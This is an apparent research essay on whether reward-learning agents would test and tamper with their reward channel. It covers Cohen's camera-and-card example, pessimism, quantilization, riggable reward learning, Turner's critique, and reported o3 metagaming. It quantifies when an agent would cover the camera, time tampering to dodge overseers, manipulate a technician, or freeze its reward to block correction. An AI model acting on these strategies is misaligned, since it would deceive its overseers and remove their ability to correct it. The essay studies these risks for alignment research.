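A pessimistic agent would treat many useful experiments as it treats the card, because its rule does not distinguish tampering with a reward from discovering a cure. A doctor might have a standard treatment that cures 80% of patients and a new one that cures either all of them or 30%. These numbers are the same as for the camera, so a doctor who reasoned by the worst case would not try the new treatment on even one patient, however many might benefit.

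Cohen and Hutter rely on the mentor to make up for this. If the mentor tries the new treatment, the agent learns from the result. The agent can also outperform its mentor in simple cases. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, because the mentor has already shown it both options. If the mentor never tried the new treatment, the agent would have no such comparison.

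For more complicated tasks, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. They ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and tentatively answer "very often". A 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. The argument would cover discoveries that follow from what the agent has already seen, but not those that require somebody to try something with a seriously uncertain result, which are the cases where experiments are most valuable.

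Making the agent safer also makes it less useful. In a post about Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act and would almost certainly be less likely to exceed human performance. He was unsure how useful a highly pessimistic agent would be. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experimental study in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

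Researchers have tried to make the idea practical. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast about RAMBO, an agent by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes that trains two neural networks against each other. One is trained to find the actions that earn the most reward, and the other to find a model of the world that fits past data reasonably well but in which those actions earn the least. He thought a scaled-up version might plausibly yield a safe agent with superhuman abilities. In his doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) concluded that pessimism based on well-measured uncertainty is a viable path to safe agents. Neither RAMBO nor the thesis removes the basic trade-off, because an agent must still disregard some bad possibilities to do anything new.

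A milder form of caution is to preserve the agent's options. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an agent that is unsure which reward function is correct. It may begin an ambitious plan, but it should pause and seek more information before taking an action that would make reward unattainable. It penalizes each possible next action by a weight λ times the average loss of future reward that the action would cause, compared with doing nothing.

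Combined with Bayes-adaptive planning, this penalty could make the agent keep postponing the camera test. Suppose honest work takes the place of doing nothing. At a credence of 10%, the test loses 0.45 on average, while postponing it by one step loses only 0.02. With λ as small as 0.05, the agent prefers to work now and test at the next step. It then makes the same choice at that step, so it could always plan to test but keep waiting until too few rewards remain to justify it.

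### Staying close to human behavior

Cohen doesn't expect ordinary progress to produce pessimistic agents, but he said on the podcast Hear This Idea that it would be bold to claim nobody could stumble upon an agent that declines to experiment.

A common training method rewards an agent for good results but penalizes it for straying from what a person would do. Developers use it because it works well, but it could also discourage an agent from testing its reward channel, even if the agent has no aversion to risk. A person asked to improve the number on the box would rarely tape a card over the camera to see what happens, so an agent that did this would risk the penalty.

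How much this helps depends on the size of the penalty relative to the benefit of testing. In a standard version, the agent multiplies the odds that a person would take an action by *e*^(gain / λ), where the gain is the extra reward from the action and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a person would run the camera test once in a million opportunities, and that we treat the test and what follows as a single choice. At a credence of 10% and a horizon of 1,000, the gain is 19.55. With λ = 10, the agent tests about once in 140,000 opportunities. If its horizon grows to 10,000, the gain is about 200, and the agent is more than 99% likely to test under the same penalty. Cohen likewise expected in 2022 that keeping agents close to human behavior would become much less useful once they were generally superhuman.

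Jessica Taylor's proposal, *quantilization*, limits the departure from human behavior more strictly. The agent imitates a person but chooses only among, for example, the 10% of that person's actions that earn the most reward. With that cutoff, any action is at most ten times as likely as it would be for the person. If a person would run the test once in a million opportunities, the agent would run it at most once in 100,000, however long its horizon.

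The limit applies to the agent's model of people, which is never perfect. Cohen explained on the podcast that a good predictor in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability, perhaps one in a million each, to actions it can't rule out, even if no person would take them. An agent that selects the best trillionth of predicted behavior can then choose freely among those actions, so it is effectively maximizing reward. He suggested an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for more demonstrations when it is unsure.

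A perfect imitator would test its reward channel as often as the people it imitates would. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, their pessimistic agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that its mentor would never take. But people do sometimes cover a sensor to check whether it works, and if the mentor might do that, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent running the same test with the card.

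## When an agent can do without the test

An expected-reward maximizer with no special caution may also never run the test, because it already knows how the test would come out, has a plan that does well under either hypothesis, or no longer sees the rewards that would give it the answer. In some of these cases the agent leaves the camera alone, and in others it covers the camera permanently without experimenting first.

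### Learning the answer from somewhere else

Suppose the agent is certain that holding up a sheet reading "1" would bring a reward of 1. Testing this would not change its credences, so its best plan would stay the same and the value of information would be zero. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, state the general rule that a Bayesian agent does not learn from an event it already knew about. If the test loses any reward, the agent does better without it.

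The agent might get this certainty from its hardware's technical manual, or from the logs of an earlier agent whose camera somebody covered. It might also be certain from the start, if its world-model was trained in advance on enough text about cameras and reinforcement learning. Cohen expects developers to build many advanced agents around such world-models, much as they reuse pre-trained models today, though he makes this point to explain why those agents would take the proximal hypothesis seriously.

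Suppose an agent with 10% credence in the proximal hypothesis finds a manual that describes a single route for its reward, from the camera to its memory. Because manuals are sometimes wrong or incomplete, the agent gives such a description a 95% chance if the proximal hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if the distal one is. The manual then multiplies the odds of the proximal hypothesis by 19. An equally reliable log from another agent multiplies them by 19 again, if its errors are independent of the manual's.

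| What the agent has read | Credence in the proximal hypothesis | Best plan without a test | Value of a certain answer, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | Work | 0.020 |
| The manual | 68% | Work | 0.136 |
| The manual and one log | 97.6% | Cover the camera | 0.012 |
| The manual and two logs | 99.9% | Cover the camera | 0.001 |

The manual alone makes a test almost seven times as valuable, because it brings the agent close to the point where working and covering the camera look equally good. It also raises the risk the agent will accept. With a long horizon, an agent with 10% credence would test only if the chance of shutdown were below 2.4%, but after reading the manual it would accept almost 15%. After the first log, the agent has little reason left to test, and it covers the camera because it expects more reward from doing so.

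Such evidence usually favors the proximal hypothesis, because an accurate account of how reward reaches the agent describes the reward channel. A document about the designers' intentions is much weaker evidence for the distal hypothesis, because the designers intended to reward a better world whichever hypothesis is true.

A manual can still give the agent a reason to leave the camera alone. It might describe a second camera, or a technician who checks the records every night and corrects false rewards. The agent would then expect a card in front of the first camera's lens to fail, or to work only until the nightly check.

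A manual may not count as evidence at all. If the two hypotheses are only rules about reward, they describe the same world, including the manual, so they make its text equally probable. The manual matters only to an agent that regards its reward as a product of the machinery, like the picture on a television. An agent that has often seen machines work as their manuals describe has good grounds for regarding its reward this way, but that view doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone.

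Past glitches avoid this difficulty because the agent actually received a reward. If a smear on the lens once made the camera read 0.6 as 0.8, and the agent knew at the time what the box showed, that reward is as informative as a deliberate test. A simpler agent could learn from the glitch without knowing what the box showed. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that accidentally corrupts its reward signal upward. The part of the agent that learns what is rewarding treats the high number as evidence that the accident was good, which makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

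An agent that could test safely would have little reason to wait for a glitch. At a credence of 10%, it loses 0.02 a step by waiting and 0.45 once by testing, so it would wait only if it expected a glitch within about 22 steps. If testing carried a 2% risk of shutdown and the agent had 100,000 rewards ahead, it would rather wait up to 80,000 steps for a glitch than test now. This is true even if putting up the card later carries the same 2% risk, because by then the agent knows that the card works. If it tests now, it takes that risk for a card it considers 90% likely to be useless.

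An agent with prior knowledge of this kind would still intervene, but without experimenting first. Overseers hoping to catch a brief, tentative test would get no such warning, and the first card they saw would be one the agent intended to keep in place.

In principle, designers could give the agent a complete and correct model of the world, with the distal hypothesis built in. The agent would then have nothing to find out. But nobody has such a model of the real world.

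### Covering the camera and working too

In the examples so far, the agent had to choose between the card and its work. But the agent could tape the card in front of the lens and go on improving the number on the box, since the card would then need little attention. Suppose this earns 1 a step if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0.79 if the distal one is. The 0.79 is 0.01 less than the agent would earn under the distal hypothesis by only working, because looking after the card takes some effort away from its work.

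At a credence of 50%, this hedge earns 0.895 a step on average. An agent that knew the answer would earn 1 or 0.8, which averages 0.9, so perfect information is worth only 0.005 a step. An agent without the hedge would earn 0.8 by working, and the same information would be worth 0.1. The difference depends on how well the agent can work while the card is up:

| Number on the box while the card is up | Best plan at *p* = 50% without the answer | Value of the answer, per step |
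|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Work, no card | 0.100 |
| 0.60 | Either | 0.100 |
| 0.70 | Card and work | 0.050 |
| 0.79 | Card and work | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | Card and work | 0 |

With the 0.79 hedge, perfect information is worth at most 0.0095 a step, whatever the agent's credence. Even so, an agent that can see its rewards would not remain uncertain and keep working for its designers indefinitely, because the hedge is itself a test. The agent receives either 1 or 0.79 on the first step, so it learns which hypothesis is true without a separate experiment.

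Hedging therefore makes the test cheaper. If the distal hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.01 on the first step instead of 0.5, and then takes the card down. The gain over steady work is

expected gain = 0.2*pT* − 0.01(1 − *p*)

and the odds at which the agent should try it fall from 2.5 / *T* to 0.05 / *T*. At a horizon of 1,000, it should put up the card at any credence above 0.005%, compared with 0.25% before. If the first reward is 1, the agent has no further reason to care about the number on the box, and it can move all its effort from working to guarding the card. The designers would have received nearly normal work for one step.

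A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses on its list would still decline the hedge, though narrowly, because the hedge earns 0.79 a step in the worst case and honest work earns 0.8.

### When the agent no longer sees its reward

The agent keeps hedging between the two hypotheses only if it cannot observe its rewards. Cohen considered such an agent in 2022. It learns from its rewards for a time, then stops receiving them and knows that it has. It still picks the plan with the highest expected reward, counting the rewards it would have received. It cannot test the hypotheses, because both now predict the same observations. Cohen argued that it should therefore maximize the average of the rewards under the two hypotheses, weighted by its credence in each.

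A capable enough agent could come close to maximizing reward under both hypotheses at once, if the world allows it. In the magic box example, Cohen expects the agent to put a card reading "1" in front of the camera. It would then devote vast resources both to protecting the card and to making the world as good as possible, which would raise the number on the box. He notes that neither aim can overwhelm the other because reward lies between 0 and 1. If the card could bring a reward of a million, a credence of one in 100,000 in the proximal hypothesis would make the card the agent's main concern.

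Hiding the rewards also raises the credence in the proximal hypothesis that the agent needs before it covers the camera. An agent that sees its rewards can try the card even at very low credences, because it can take the card down after one disappointing reward. An agent that doesn't see them must either leave the card up or never put it up, and it never learns whether it chose correctly, so its horizon makes no difference. With the hedge available, it covers the camera only if its credence exceeds 4.8%. If it has to choose between the card and its work, the threshold is 71%.

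Overseers also deter the agent more, because the card now has to stay up permanently, not just for a few seconds. At a credence of 10%, the agent would put the card up only if the chance of being shut down for it were below about 1.4%.

Hiding the rewards can therefore prevent the intervention as well as the experiment, if the agent gives the proximal hypothesis low enough credence. At higher credences, the agent still puts up the card, but it also keeps working. Its designers are much better off than they would be with an agent that has run the test and now optimizes only what the camera sees.

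The designers would have to be careful about timing, because an agent that was waiting for a safer moment to test loses its reason to wait if it learns that its rewards will disappear tomorrow. At a credence of 10%, with 1,000 hidden rewards to come, knowing the answer beforehand is worth about 9 units more than hedging without it. A manual could still shift the credence of an agent that regards its reward as a product of the machinery.

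Cohen identified three existing proposals that limit what an agent can learn about its goal in a similar way.

Tom Everitt's doctoral thesis describes an agent that sees its actual rewards but works out which rewards it would have seen if it had followed a fixed policy known to be safe. It judges its plans using only what it would have learned from those counterfactual rewards. If the safe policy never covers the camera, holding up a sheet of paper cannot change the agent's relative credence in the two hypotheses, so the agent has no reason to do it. Everitt and Hutter note that the agent cannot ask for a particular kind of information and can get it only if the fixed policy would have come across it. They suggest that a policy that seeks knowledge might be a good choice, but such a policy might well cover the camera, and the agent would then have a reason to find out what reward that would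 have brought.

In inverse reward design, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent treats the reward function it trained on as evidence about a true one that it never sees. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues summarize the method, the agent assumes that

chance that the designers chose a given reward function ∝ *e*^(true reward of the behavior it produces in training)

If the agent could not cover the camera during training, rewarding the number on the box and rewarding the camera's reading would have produced the same behavior there. The designers' choice is then no evidence of which of the two they wanted. Covering the camera later would not help the agent decide, because no reward arrives outside training.

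Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed an agent that learns from the state of the world when it starts. People have already arranged that world to suit themselves, so the agent infers what they wanted by considering what they might have done to produce it. In Cohen's version, the agent can keep investigating that initial state, but it can never learn more about its goal than the whole state would reveal. A sheet of paper that it holds up today was not part of that state, so the agent gains nothing from the test, although it may still have reason to investigate the past.

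Each of these agents would keep some credence in both hypotheses, and nobody can say in advance how much. Cohen thought Everitt's proposal was the most likely of the three to work as intended, leaving aside how much computation it would need. For the other two, he had tried to specify what the agent should assume about the options people had when they designed its reward or shaped its world, but could not do so even in theory. All three agents also become less able to refine their understanding of their goal. Cohen expects continual learning to be extremely useful to advanced agents, so he doubts many developers would give it up without a good reason.

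### Choosing the answer instead of finding it

An agent whose actions can change what it learns about its reward may prefer to produce a convenient answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whichever goal is named by the first parent asked. Succeeding as a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while succeeding as a doctor earns 1.

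If the parents always agree, the child discovers a fact by asking either of them. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning *uninfluenceable*, because what the child learns depends only on the environment. But if the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. This learning is *riggable*, meaning that the reward function the agent expects to end up with depends on what it does.

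The agent asks its mother because it values a plan by the reward function it will have learned by the end. It would ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 for either career, because it would get 9 instead of 1. But asking its father would then have earned more under either career's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues proved that, for every riggable process, an agent will make this kind of certain sacrifice under some reassignment of the reward functions to the possible answers. This never happens if the process is unriggable.

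They also trained agents in a small grid with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other, where each step lost the agent 0.1. The money was worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her before collecting the money, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them. Until it asked, each career counted for half, so it went for the money and valued doing so at 4.9. It earned −0.1 by a doctor's standard, when it could have earned 0.9.

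An ordinary expected-reward maximizer would not give up reward to hear an answer it could already predict, as the first agent did, or refuse a useful answer, as the second did. Free information is guaranteed not to hurt an agent only if learning it changes nothing else, and here the answer changed what counted as reward.

Cohen's agent, by contrast, tampers with its reward after the test but cannot rig the test itself. It has a single set of beliefs about what its reward depends on, and as Everitt and Hutter point out, a Bayesian agent cannot plan to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction. Holding up a sheet of paper reveals whether reward follows the camera but doesn't make it do so.

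An agent could do without the test if it had a separate module that decided whether the box or the camera counts, and the module accepted whatever a technician told it. Suppose the agent can earn 1 a step with a card if the module settles on the camera, and 0.8 if it settles on the box. Over 1,000 steps, the agent would give up as much as 200 units of reward to get the technician to say "camera", whether or not that was correct. It would intervene on the technician first and on the camera afterwards.

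The agent gains by rigging the answer only if four conditions hold. It must pursue reward while it is still learning what reward is, and its actions must affect which answer it gets. One answer must be easier to satisfy than another, by more than the agent gives up to obtain it. The agent must also value its plans by whichever answer it ends up with. A Bayesian agent that treats the technician's statement as evidence would not meet this last condition, because it would discount a statement it had arranged.

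An agent can still gain by manipulating its reward function even if it cannot change the average answer. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

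*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* extends the problem to several assistants that learn from people. Its abstract describes how one agent may benefit from manipulating another's reward function to change the other's behavior. Another agent's log would then be weaker evidence about the camera, since that agent might have written it to influence its readers.

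Armstrong and colleagues' remedy resembles Everitt's counterfactual rewards. Suppose an agent is told to maximize whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now. It can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximize what somebody would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because it can't learn from its own message what would otherwise have been there. In the grid, this kind of agent aimed for whatever the mother would have said, and went straight to the money or the stethoscope when it already knew her answer. But the designers must settle much more in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable.

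## Whether an agent would refuse a test that could change its goals

The child who chose which parent to ask had no goal until a parent supplied one. An agent that already has firm goals might see the reward from a test as a danger to them. A reader commenting on Cohen's 2022 essay defending his argument described a monk who realizes that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation he has experienced. He still declines it because taking it would shift his desires toward the drug and away from things he cares about now, such as seeing other people smile.

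The commenter accepted that an advanced agent would think of the proximal hypothesis (Assumption 1), but doubted that it would therefore run the test. The abstract by Cohen and colleagues describes an agent whose observations "inform it about its goal". If such an agent gets a reward of 1 while the sheet of paper is up, it learns something about what to pursue. The monk doesn't use pleasure to find out what to pursue, so the drug could only show him how his brain responds to narcotics, which he already knows.

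A monk who cared only about reward might also decline a drug that would ruin the rest of his life, so his refusal doesn't show that he cares about something else. A commenter on Alex Turner's *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggested that many people avoid drugs mainly because of this kind of harm, and would try direct stimulation of the brain's reward system if it worked reliably. The monk is a counterexample only if he refuses a drug that would bring him more reward over his whole life.

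*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, explains how an agent could come to refuse a test that might change its goals. Many agents plan with a learned value function, which estimates from past rewards how good a plan is. The actual reward arrives only after the agent has acted. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug may rate taking it as bad and therefore refuse it, even though their brain would reward it. Some people even change their own reward system to match their values, as when a person addicted to opioids takes naltrexone.

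Cohen has a different explanation for why people don't pursue pleasure at all costs. He thinks evolution gave them many of their wants directly, so their behavior is weak evidence about an agent trained only by reward. But an agent without innate wants could still refuse for the reason in the critique. It would need only a learned estimate that covering the camera is bad. If the estimate were uncertain instead, and the agent took that into account, it could still have a reason to find out.

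### Reward as a force on the agent

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". The training methods he had in mind adjust the agent so that whatever it did before a high reward becomes more likely. The agent doesn't need to think about reward. For example, if people reward a robot for putting trash in a can, it becomes more inclined to notice and collect trash.

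Suppose the robot later works out that its reward comes from a button. It can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often. If it cares about picking up trash, it has no reason to press based on this prediction and some reason not to, because a robot devoted to a button wouldn't pick up the trash.

The size of this effect matters. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of this type, training changes an agent's tendency to cover the camera instead of working as follows:

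change in log-odds of covering = learning rate × (reward received − reward expected) × (1 − chance of covering)

Suppose the agent covers the camera once in 1,000 opportunities, expects a reward of 0.8 and has a learning rate of 0.1. A reward of 1 then adds about 0.02 to the log-odds, which makes covering the camera about 2% more likely. If the expected reward stayed at 0.8, the agent would need nearly 400 such rewards to become as likely to cover the camera as to work.

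With these settings, a single test would do little to change the agent's goals. The danger would be greater if the learning rate were higher or if the agent generalized from one success to every kind of tampering. An agent that doesn't know how strongly training will change it has to allow for either a small change or a large one. Many training methods collect a batch of experience before they adjust anything, so the agent may learn the test's result while its goals are intact, with the change affecting a later version of it.

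*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. The sheet of paper changes the input, not the reward function. But while training continues, the resulting reward also changes the agent.

### The same test for two agents

A one-step test is worth 19.55 units of reward to an agent that treats reward as evidence of what to pursue, has 10% credence in the proximal hypothesis, and has 1,000 rewards to come. This figure, calculated earlier, excludes any risk of shutdown.

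Now suppose an agent has settled goals and cares about the number on the box itself. It gives the same 10% credence to the hypothesis that its reward follows the camera, but it would do the same honest work whether or not that was true. Just being told the answer by a technician would therefore leave it no better or worse off.

To get the answer by testing, it has to neglect its work for one step, and the number on the box falls from 0.8 to 0.3. It also risks receiving a reward that changes what it wants. Suppose a reward of 1 has a 5% chance of turning it into an agent that covers the camera for good. By its present standard, the test changes the total over its horizon by

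−0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 × *p* × (*T* − 1)

| Steps the agent cares about (*T*) | Gain from testing if reward is evidence | Gain from testing if goals are settled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.25 | −0.52 |
| 100 | 1.55 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 19.55 | −3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20,000 | about −2,500 |

A long horizon gives the agent that treats reward as evidence more reason to run the test, because it can use the answer for longer. It gives the agent with settled goals more reason to refuse, because a successor with changed goals would have longer to neglect the box. The guarantee that free information never hurts doesn't apply to the second agent, because the test can change its goals as well as its beliefs.

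On Hear This Idea, an interviewer suggested that an agent might rewrite its own code to make itself sure where its reward came from. Cohen replied that the agent would not expect this to bring high reward, since it would lose the ability to consider a hypothesis that might be correct. So an agent that treats reward as evidence would refuse an edit that removed hypotheses, but welcome a test that gave it evidence about them.

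An agent that refuses the test might still tamper with its reward channel. Pope remarked that an AI would probably want control over its reward button, if only to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse, and he classed this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking. In the REINFORCE formula, a reward equal to the expected reward produces no update. An agent whose usual reward is 0.8 could therefore protect its goals by taping up a card that reads 0.8, and training would no longer reinforce or discourage anything it did.

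This plan would work only if reward follows what the camera sees, so the agent would have a reason to find out whether it does. It could test this by showing the camera a sheet reading 0.7. If the reward then fell to 0.7, the agent would know that the card could work, and the disappointing reward would make it slightly less inclined to cover the camera for its own sake. An agent with settled goals may therefore have a reason to experiment, but with a number other than 1 on the paper. Its designers would still lose their means of correcting it, just as surely as if it had written a 1.

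### Learning an unfamiliar video game

Cohen's reply to Turner and Pope relies on his example of an agent that keeps encountering unfamiliar video games. It can't know in advance whether a game awards points for collecting coins, avoiding them or reaching a door, so it has to use its early plays to find out.

Cohen asked his critics on Twitter how an agent could do this without testing theories about the origin of reward. They answered that it would do it the way people do, by starting with expectations about what counts as success and revising them for each game. Cohen thought this was just another description of testing theories about the origin of reward. If the score measures success, an agent that tries to find out what causes success and then does it is also trying to find out what causes reward and doing that.

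Cohen then extended the argument beyond games. An agent that performs well in a wide range of settings must be able to use this strategy, because some settings require it. Once the agent finds that the strategy works in those settings, it should at least consider using it in others, where Cohen expects the strategy to work too.

Cohen does not think the agent's deeper motive matters. The agent may love games, be competitive, or have some odd attachment to points. He compared this to predicting what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, which one can do without knowing why he wanted to. Cohen counts an agent as deliberately maximizing reward, whatever its motive, if it refines its idea of success by watching its reward and then pursues success. He conceded that Assumption 1 should have made it clearer that the agent will model where its reward comes from, not just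 that it could.

On Hear This Idea, he suggested avoiding the word "reward". The argument needs only an observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal, such as the on-screen score for an agent playing Mario, or a person occasionally saying "perfect, that's great" for a chatbot. Like any reward, these observations arrive through a physical channel, so the agent can intervene on them. The Mario agent would have reason to change the displayed score to learn whether it should care about the score itself or the game events that normally raise it.

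### Points gained by cheating

The commenter who described the monk replied that someone who plays a game to win doesn't want points gained by cheating. Such a player behaves like a reward maximizer only if "reward" means the score the player would have received without cheating. The player studies the score closely and experiments in the game, but doesn't want to tamper with the console to change the displayed score.

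Cohen can describe this player as an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis, as he does with a program that just wants to win at chess. But an agent with any doubt about that hypothesis differs from the player. Suppose a fault adds a thousand unearned points to the scoreboard. An agent with 10% credence in the proximal hypothesis takes this as strong evidence that it should pursue the displayed score, while a player who wants to win concludes that the scoreboard is broken and keeps playing.

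The commenter's point is that an agent can learn about means while its ultimate goals stay fixed. A player in a new game learns from the score that collecting coins works as a means of winning. The player already had the goal of winning fairly before the game started, and nothing on the screen needs to change it. The video game argument therefore shows that a versatile agent experiments to find out what a score rewards, but not that the agent would regard a falsified score as a success.

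Training could still teach the agent to run the test. If some of the games had bugs that gave away points, and training rewarded those points like any others, the agent would learn to exploit bugs. An agent that refused to cheat would score worse, so training would tend to remove that reluctance. But this pressure exists only where cheating raises the score during training. If nobody has ever covered the camera, an agent that cares about the box and one that cares about the camera have earned identical rewards, so training has not favored either.

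Turner makes this point about selection in general. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, then selecting agents for reward also selects them for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that. On the podcast, Cohen responded to the same comparison by saying that evolution is slow and can select only on what actually happens, so it could not prepare people for sperm banks before they existed. He said a training program with a model of the world can simulate unusual situations and train the agent on those as well.

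To simulate covering the camera, a program would have to assume a reward, because the record doesn't show what reward a covered camera brings. It might represent this uncertainty by letting reward follow the camera in 10% of its simulations and the box in the other 90%. An agent trained on such simulations, each 1,000 steps long, would earn the most by testing once and then acting on the result. Training could therefore produce an agent that experiments on its reward, even if nobody built in a desire to maximize reward and the training method itself never planned ahead. This would not happen if the program's model of the world included only the box.

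### What the two sides still dispute

The two sides disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. Turner's 2022 essay was about methods that adjust an agent's habits without giving it a model of the world to plan with. He accepted that AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, would maximize reward, but doubted that real training leads to anything like AIXI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the argument by Cohen and colleagues for the claim that an agent's optimal strategy for maximizing reward, if feasible, is to preserve itself and tamper with its reward. That claim leaves open whether training produces an agent that aims to maximize reward.

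In a 2025 essay, Turner still rejects the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition. In a forum comment posted as TurnTrout about OpenAI's research into misbehaving models, he objected to comparing AIs to people who already want money. He wrote that an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is at first only updated by it.

But he has withdrawn one of his earlier arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent would form other goals before it knew what reward was, much as people love their friends before they learn about the brain. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about getting it, which training could then strengthen. He also thinks developers could probably make a language model prioritize reward by telling it to, and that models may copy the stereotype of the smart AI that always seeks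 reward. He therefore thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether AIs would care about literal reward. One thought it quite plausible, while another found it as strange as expecting evolution to produce people who spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes. They also disagreed about whether it matters, since an AI in use may have no reward signal left to overwrite. An AI that keeps learning after release probably would have one, and developers who expected it to seek reward would need to focus on making the reward channel hard to tamper with.

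Turner has said that to prove his prediction wrong, someone would have to publish a credible demonstration of a system that, after standard training, chose extra reward over completing its task. The system would have to do so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and try to influence the reward signal itself. Its developers must not have instructed it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

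An agent that held up a card whenever it could would meet this standard, because it would be deceiving the process that assigns its reward. Cohen's agent might not meet it, even if it cared only about reward. If it thought researchers were watching and would shut it down for tampering, it would choose the task nearly every time, and so would an agent like the monk.

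## What trained AI systems do when they are unsure how they are scored

Turner's standard applies to a system that already prefers reward to its task. Cohen predicts an earlier behavior, in which an agent that is still unsure what its reward depends on acts to find out. Trained systems do several things that look similar.

Suppose a language model writes code, and an automatic grader scores it by running tests. If the model has learned that the grader never tries negative numbers, it may not bother to handle them. It is then exploiting a known flaw and learns nothing by doing so. If it opens the grading script to see what the script checks, it is probing the grader. It is unsure what earns a high score, but it may already assume that the score is what matters, or it may just need to know what the job requires. To run the kind of test Cohen describes, the model would have to be unsure whether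 its score depends on the code's quality or the grader's output. It would then make the two disagree and see which one the score followed.

The prediction that a reward-maximizing agent would experiment on its reward channel can be confirmed directly only if a model runs a test to learn how it is scored. Such a test should leave a recognizable pattern. The model would give up some score to run it, would do so more readily when many scored steps remained, and would stop once it had the answer. Its later behavior would depend on that answer.

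### Whether language models explore when exploring pays

Researchers can check Assumption 2, about rational learning, without involving a reward channel. They often use bandit problems, a general form of Thompson's choice between two treatments. The model repeatedly picks among a few options with unknown payoffs and must decide how long to keep trying the ones that look worse.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes two tasks with two options each. In the first task, both options gave a reward 25% of the time. In the second, one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. Language models explored too little in both tasks because they learned slowly and then stuck rigidly to their choices. Making their output more random changed how this behavior looked but not the underlying strategy. Sticking to one option in the first task did not reduce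 the expected reward, but the models couldn't have known in advance that the options were equal.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that, in a task with four options and 300 rounds, people came closest to the earnings of a player who always picked the best option. Language models did much worse. Standard exploration algorithms did too, so a poor result on this task doesn't by itself mean that a system ignores the value of information.

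Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Every model they studied was worse than a simple linear regression at picking the best option from past results. But the models were useful for exploring a large set of options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates. A model might therefore be better at thinking of a way to test its reward channel that uses few resources, which Assumption 4 requires, than at judging whether the test is worth running.

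Some of the weakness may come from how developers use the models. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent that uses language models for the steps of Thompson sampling. The amount of randomness mattered a great deal because it affected which hypothesis the agent drew as well as which option it picked. However, the comparison rests on only 20 trials.

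These results count against Assumption 2 for the models that researchers have tested, but they are weaker evidence about the camera case. Payoffs in a bandit problem are usually noisy, whereas putting a sheet of paper in front of the lens produces a clear result at once. An agent that gives up on a noisy option too early might still see the value of a one-step experiment. Most of these studies also date from 2025, and models have improved considerably since then.

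### Models that look for their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for written reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond the task's own story. Metagaming became more common both on capability tests and on tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On tests of intended behavior, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it was probably taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

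In one closely examined environment, the model also considered a growing range of hypotheses about what earned reward. Across environments, it searched more often for a grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since metagaming rose even in an environment where the amount of reasoning hardly changed. This is good evidence for part of Assumption 1: a trained model can come up with several accounts of where its reward comes from unprompted.

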